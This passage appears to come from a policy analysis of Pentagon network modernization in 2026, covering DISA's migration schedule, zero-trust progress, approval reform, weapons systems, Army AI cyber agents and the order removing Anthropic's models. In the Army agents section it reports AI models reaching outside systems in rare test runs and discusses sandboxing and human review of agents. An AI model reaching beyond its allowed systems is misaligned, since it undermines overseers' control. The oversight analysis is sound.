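The project was still at an early stage in late August. DISA had issued two "sources sought" notices, which ask companies whether they could do a job and normally come before a request for bids. The second gave companies about a day to answer. Even if the move had started that week, DISA would have had to transfer 231,000 people in 25 months, or more than 9,000 a month. If a contractor starts in April 2027, DISA will have 18 months and will need to transfer almost 13,000 a month.

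As proof of experience, DISA asked for one or two past projects with about 12,000 users at 20 sites. The contractor would have to complete the equivalent of one such project every month for a year and a half. The commands have almost six times as many users as DISA had moved by March, and DISA must keep moving the defense agencies at the same time.

Davies also asked DISA to work out what resources the move would need, so she apparently set the deadline before she had a full estimate. But the commands have a firm date and an order to switch. The services had neither with MyTravel, the failed travel system.

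### Zero trust and Thunderdome

If an intruder steals a supply clerk's password on an older network, the password may be enough to reach many machines that accept any user already inside. Under zero trust, a "policy enforcement point" screens each request before letting it through. It can check whether the department manages the clerk's laptop and whether a supply clerk has any reason to open a file of targets. Zero trust also relies on "microsegmentation", dividing the network into very small zones.

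This makes late patching less dangerous, because an intruder who takes over an unpatched server has trouble getting any further. But the server remains unpatched, and many legacy systems can't support the checks.

DISA's version is called Thunderdome. Stanton told senators in March that it was "proven" and expanding rapidly as defense agencies moved to DoDNet, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He gave no figures in the open session, and there is little public evidence from test attacks to check the claim.

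The department signed its zero trust strategy in 2022. To reach the "target level", organizations must complete 91 activities by September 30, 2027, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. In April 2024, officials said the department was on track (Department of War's *DOD Cyber Officials Detail Progress on Zero Trust Framework Roadmap*). By the following month, their superiors had asked them to finish significantly sooner, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024).

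The 14 percent figure, released the following February, covered all 58 of the department's components, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. Col. Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the zero trust office, said the department was doing well but was "not anywhere close to being done."

Even counting from the end of 2022, the department had completed only about half a percentage point a month. To finish the remaining 86 percent in the 31 months Kipe had left, it needed almost 2.8 points a month, about five times the earlier pace. "On track" was therefore a generous description in 2024, though this test is crude because an organization may spend two years buying equipment and then complete many activities at once.

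The figure is now nearly two years old, and the deadline is less than ten months away. It counts tasks that organizations reported completing, and doesn't show how well the finished parts would stop an intruder. The Air Force has a scorecard that covers how quickly staff contain threats and how reliably they verify devices, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office*. The service's goals for fiscal 2026 included two hands-on attack simulations a year. The results would be much more informative than a count of completed tasks.

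Identity management and data tagging were two of the difficulties in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). Tagging means labeling data so that a checkpoint can determine who may open it, which is a huge job for an organization with decades of unlabeled files. Identity management is difficult when access records exist only on paper, because software can't check them. The department is replacing a decades-old paper form for requesting access with an automated process, according to the Department of War's *In the News*.

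The commands are supposed to get zero trust by moving to DoDNet, but their deadline for the move is a year after the zero trust deadline in Resnick's plan. A command that moves in the final year will either miss the zero trust target or have to install the protections on a network it is about to leave.

### Davies's plan and faster approval

Davies described a wider plan to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March, with four "pillars":

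- Infrastructure: undersea cables, fiber, satellite links, 5G and data centers.
- Software: faster delivery of new programs, and the modernization or retirement of business systems.
- Security: zero trust, continuous monitoring and reform of the authority to operate, the approval that software needs before use.
- People: clearer responsibilities, better pay and new training for cyber staff.

The plan addresses overdue replacement and redesign, and the security work could speed up patching. But Davies gave no dates, costs or measures of success in her opening statement, which is understandable because she had only recently taken office. Without them, outsiders cannot yet judge whether the plan is working.

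The approval reform is the most concrete part. Davies wants security test results to accompany the software so that they are easier to reuse, a practice she called "inheritance". The department would store the results in shared databases, scan code automatically and continue checking for risks after approval. The newly appointed chief information security officer is responsible for the work.

Faster approval would help most where the security review delays an upgrade. If ten offices each wait six months for permission to install the same new operating system, reusing one office's tests could save the other nine most of that time. Faster approval wouldn't help an office that has no money for the upgrade or nobody to install it.

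Senator Rosen's warning about bad code spreading applies especially to shared tests. Suppose ten organizations want the same program, it contains hidden malicious code, and any one test has a 20 percent chance of missing that code. (These figures are invented.)

| How they test | Average number that install it | Chance that all ten install it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate tests | 2 | About 1 in 10 million |
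| One shared test | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| One better shared test, with a 5 percent chance of a miss | 0.5 | 1 in 20 |

If organizations test separately, at least one will almost certainly find the code and can warn the others, but that safeguard is lost when they all rely on one shared test. Rosen is therefore right that reuse raises the risk of a department-wide failure, even though the average number of infected organizations stays the same. Spending some of the savings on a better test would lower the average, but a department-wide failure would still be much more likely than with ten separate tests.

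The table exaggerates the advantage of separate testing, because testers who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Slow approval also does not protect against code that becomes malicious after approval, as in the SolarWinds attack. Davies's proposal for constant checking would help more with this than a longer initial review. Rosen herself wanted a streamlined process, provided it included good audits.

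### Standard equipment and people who can run it

Stanton argues for standard networks partly because changes to them are easier to test. If the department used five models of firewall, four models of router and three versions of an operating system, a change affecting all three could involve up to 60 combinations (5 × 4 × 3). A technician who had tested the change on one combination couldn't be sure it would work on the other 59. With two of each, there would be at most eight combinations.

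The other part is about training. According to Lawrence, he said at Billington that cyber operators need standard equipment, as tank and aircraft crews do. A soldier who learns one tank can crew another of the same model, but a network technician who moves to a new base may find unfamiliar equipment and settings that only the previous technician understood.

Zero trust makes training more urgent. Harper reported that Stanton asked an audience in November whether anyone there had operated a zero trust network. He also listed the devices they would need to configure. He said that giving such a system to a combatant command and expecting the staff to run it properly "is a dream" without training. A misconfigured checkpoint could let an intruder through or keep a commander from seeing urgent data.

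In his view, standard networks can have different rules in different places. He said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" into SIPRNet, but he would let that commander take risks with data inside the corps's own area, and a security device would check anything that left it. This answers part of Rosen's objection that the services need to fit technology to their own work, but it leaves open who decides what the standard includes.

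The department is short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). It is making AI a mandatory part of its cyber training and plans to test applicants on a cyber range instead of relying on their degrees. Davies has argued that the department must "throw technology at the cyber problem" and use its skilled people more effectively (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*).

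When an organization can't fix a flaw, it normally writes a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the flaw and when it should be repaired. In August, Stanton criticized the continued reliance on these plans, according to *Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks* (Jamison, 2026). His most direct proposal on late patching was for the department to treat open flaws as deferred maintenance and hold commanders accountable for the operational risk.

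Requiring commanders to report overdue server repairs as they report broken tanks could be a cheap and useful change. A commander who has to report that a third of the unit's servers are overdue has a reason to schedule the downtime. The plans may also make neglect feel like progress, because a flaw looks managed once its form is filled out. But the requirement would make some commanders answer for flaws they lack the staff or money to fix, and they might respond by looking for fewer flaws.

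### Weapons and base controls

Bernstein reported that by December 2026, defense leaders had turned their attention to legacy hardware in weapons and operational technology. Operational technology includes fire suppression, door locks, shipyard equipment and medical devices, according to Defense Daily. The same commentary says these systems received less attention than ordinary IT after the department adopted its zero trust strategy in 2022.

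Rear Adm. Tracy Hines of US Space Command said that space operations face more non-physical threats as operational technology connects to commercial and office systems, according to MeriTalk. If an intruder shuts off a ground station's cooling, the station can't control a satellite, even if its computers are secure.

Resnick's December 2025 slides listed zero trust guidance for operational technology as delivered and guidance for weapons as coming soon. Guidance is an early step, because each owner then has to find the devices, work out which can support the controls, and pay for the changes. An opinion piece in ThreatBeat called the 2035 date for weapons "soft" and accused the department of complacency. The criticism is fair on urgency, since the deadline is eight years after the one for office networks. But some delay is unavoidable, because engineers have to show that a new security check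 won't stop a missile from launching.

Under the Air Force's plan, a component that fails a security check must shut down or isolate itself, with no return to an unsecured state, according to Defense-Aerospace. Shutting down an office laptop only interrupts someone's work, but shutting down a fire suppression system or a radar could be more dangerous than the intrusion. The Air Force also planned to combine sensor data from base utilities with its IT monitoring, which is safer because it lets defenders watch old equipment without changing it. Another planned change would make zero trust a requirement in aircraft certification. That would help keep new aircraft from adding to the problem but might do little for those already in service.

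### The Army's AI agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents that do the work of its cyber staff. It began with nearly a dozen people under a colonel and a handful of roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

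The agents first train and work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Human operators check what the agents do and retrain them before both move on to the next task. The task force gradually loosens the agents' restrictions and lets them work on the Army's own part of the department's networks. It also shares its tools with Cyber Defense Command.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is reassuring but weak evidence, because he didn't say how many tasks they had done. Anthropic's models reached outside systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs. If the Army's agents strayed at that rate, there would be about a 96 percent chance of no incidents in 1,000 runs. The comparison is rough, since the Army's agents have different jobs and tighter supervision. Eubank also didn't say how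 many intrusions or flaws the agents had found, so their usefulness is uncertain too.

Project Griffin is a separate Army effort to buy defensive agents from industry. The Army received more than 100 submissions, cut them to ten and then to two, and was due to announce the winners on October 16. A unit called Task Force Secure will run the agents, which are meant to respond to attacks faster than a human team can. The project was still at the contract stage in October.

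Neither effort replaces old equipment or redesigns a network. Detection has been weak since DISA's tests in the 1990s, and agents could reduce the danger from the backlog by noticing intruders sooner. But they also add software to protect. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the department had to adopt advanced AI "at speed" for its cyber forces while securing the models and the systems they run on.

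### A wrong change and a digital twin

Stanton objects to careless use of agents because of how it could affect troops. An agent looking for unnecessary openings might find a network port that has carried no traffic for 60 days and close it. That would be good practice on an office network, but the port might belong to a backup radio link that an infantry unit uses only when its main link fails. Nobody would notice the mistake until the unit was under fire and switched to the backup.

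The problem in this example is that the agent lacks a fact an experienced operator might know, not that it has gone rogue or misunderstood its instructions. That is why Stanton insists that operators understand what their agents are doing.

The digital twin he suggests would let the operators check an agent's changes in advance. They would build a simulated copy of the network, including its devices, settings and normal traffic. The agent would make its change there, and the operators would test whether every important circuit still worked, including the backups. They could also switch off a main link in the simulation to see what happens. They would make the change on the real network only after these tests, preferably with a quick way to undo it.

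A twin can't include a device that nobody knows about, and an inventory might miss a device like the radio link in the example. Old systems with unusual settings are also the hardest to copy. Standardization would help because one accurate model of a common design could serve many sites.

Human checks are also slow. If an agent proposes 500 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the department would need more than ten full-time reviewers. It could let agents make routine changes to office laptops and keep people in charge of circuits that serve troops. By November, Stanton himself was saying that the department had to defend its networks "agentically" to keep up with attackers, according to Harper. His objection is therefore to automating widely before networks are simplified and operators are trained.

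### The order to remove Anthropic's models

While the Army was building agents, the department was trying to remove Anthropic, a leading AI supplier, from its systems. The department had wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 6, Davies ordered its products off defense systems within 180 days, by about September 2.

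The order allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Firstpost's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. At the March hearing, Senator Jack Reed found it odd that the department was still using a product it considered a risk. Davies replied that the department would not disrupt current operations. She knew of no estimate of the cost of replacing the models, but said it had designed its data systems to work with several kinds of AI.

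The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one on defense procurement and a separate federal law on supply chains, according to the company's court filing (Anthropic, 2026). On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the defense law, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. A week later, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

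On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for the department. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request. For now, the department has lost under one law and won under the other, so it still has a legal basis for keeping Anthropic out.

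The best-documented effect on network defense is the exception the department made for Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department, was using Mythos in April despite the blacklist. In May, Stone reported that the department was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, even as it phased out Anthropic's other products. Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" and said that rival models would soon catch up.

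Michael was probably right about the rivals, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest British test network by December. The department had also agreed with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to MeriTalk. A lasting shortage of capable models therefore seems unlikely.

The change could still have slowed the department down. Technicians can swap one model for another in minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A team that had built its flaw-finding tools around Claude would also have to retest them with a new model. No public evidence shows that the order left a particular flaw unpatched or helped an intruder get in.
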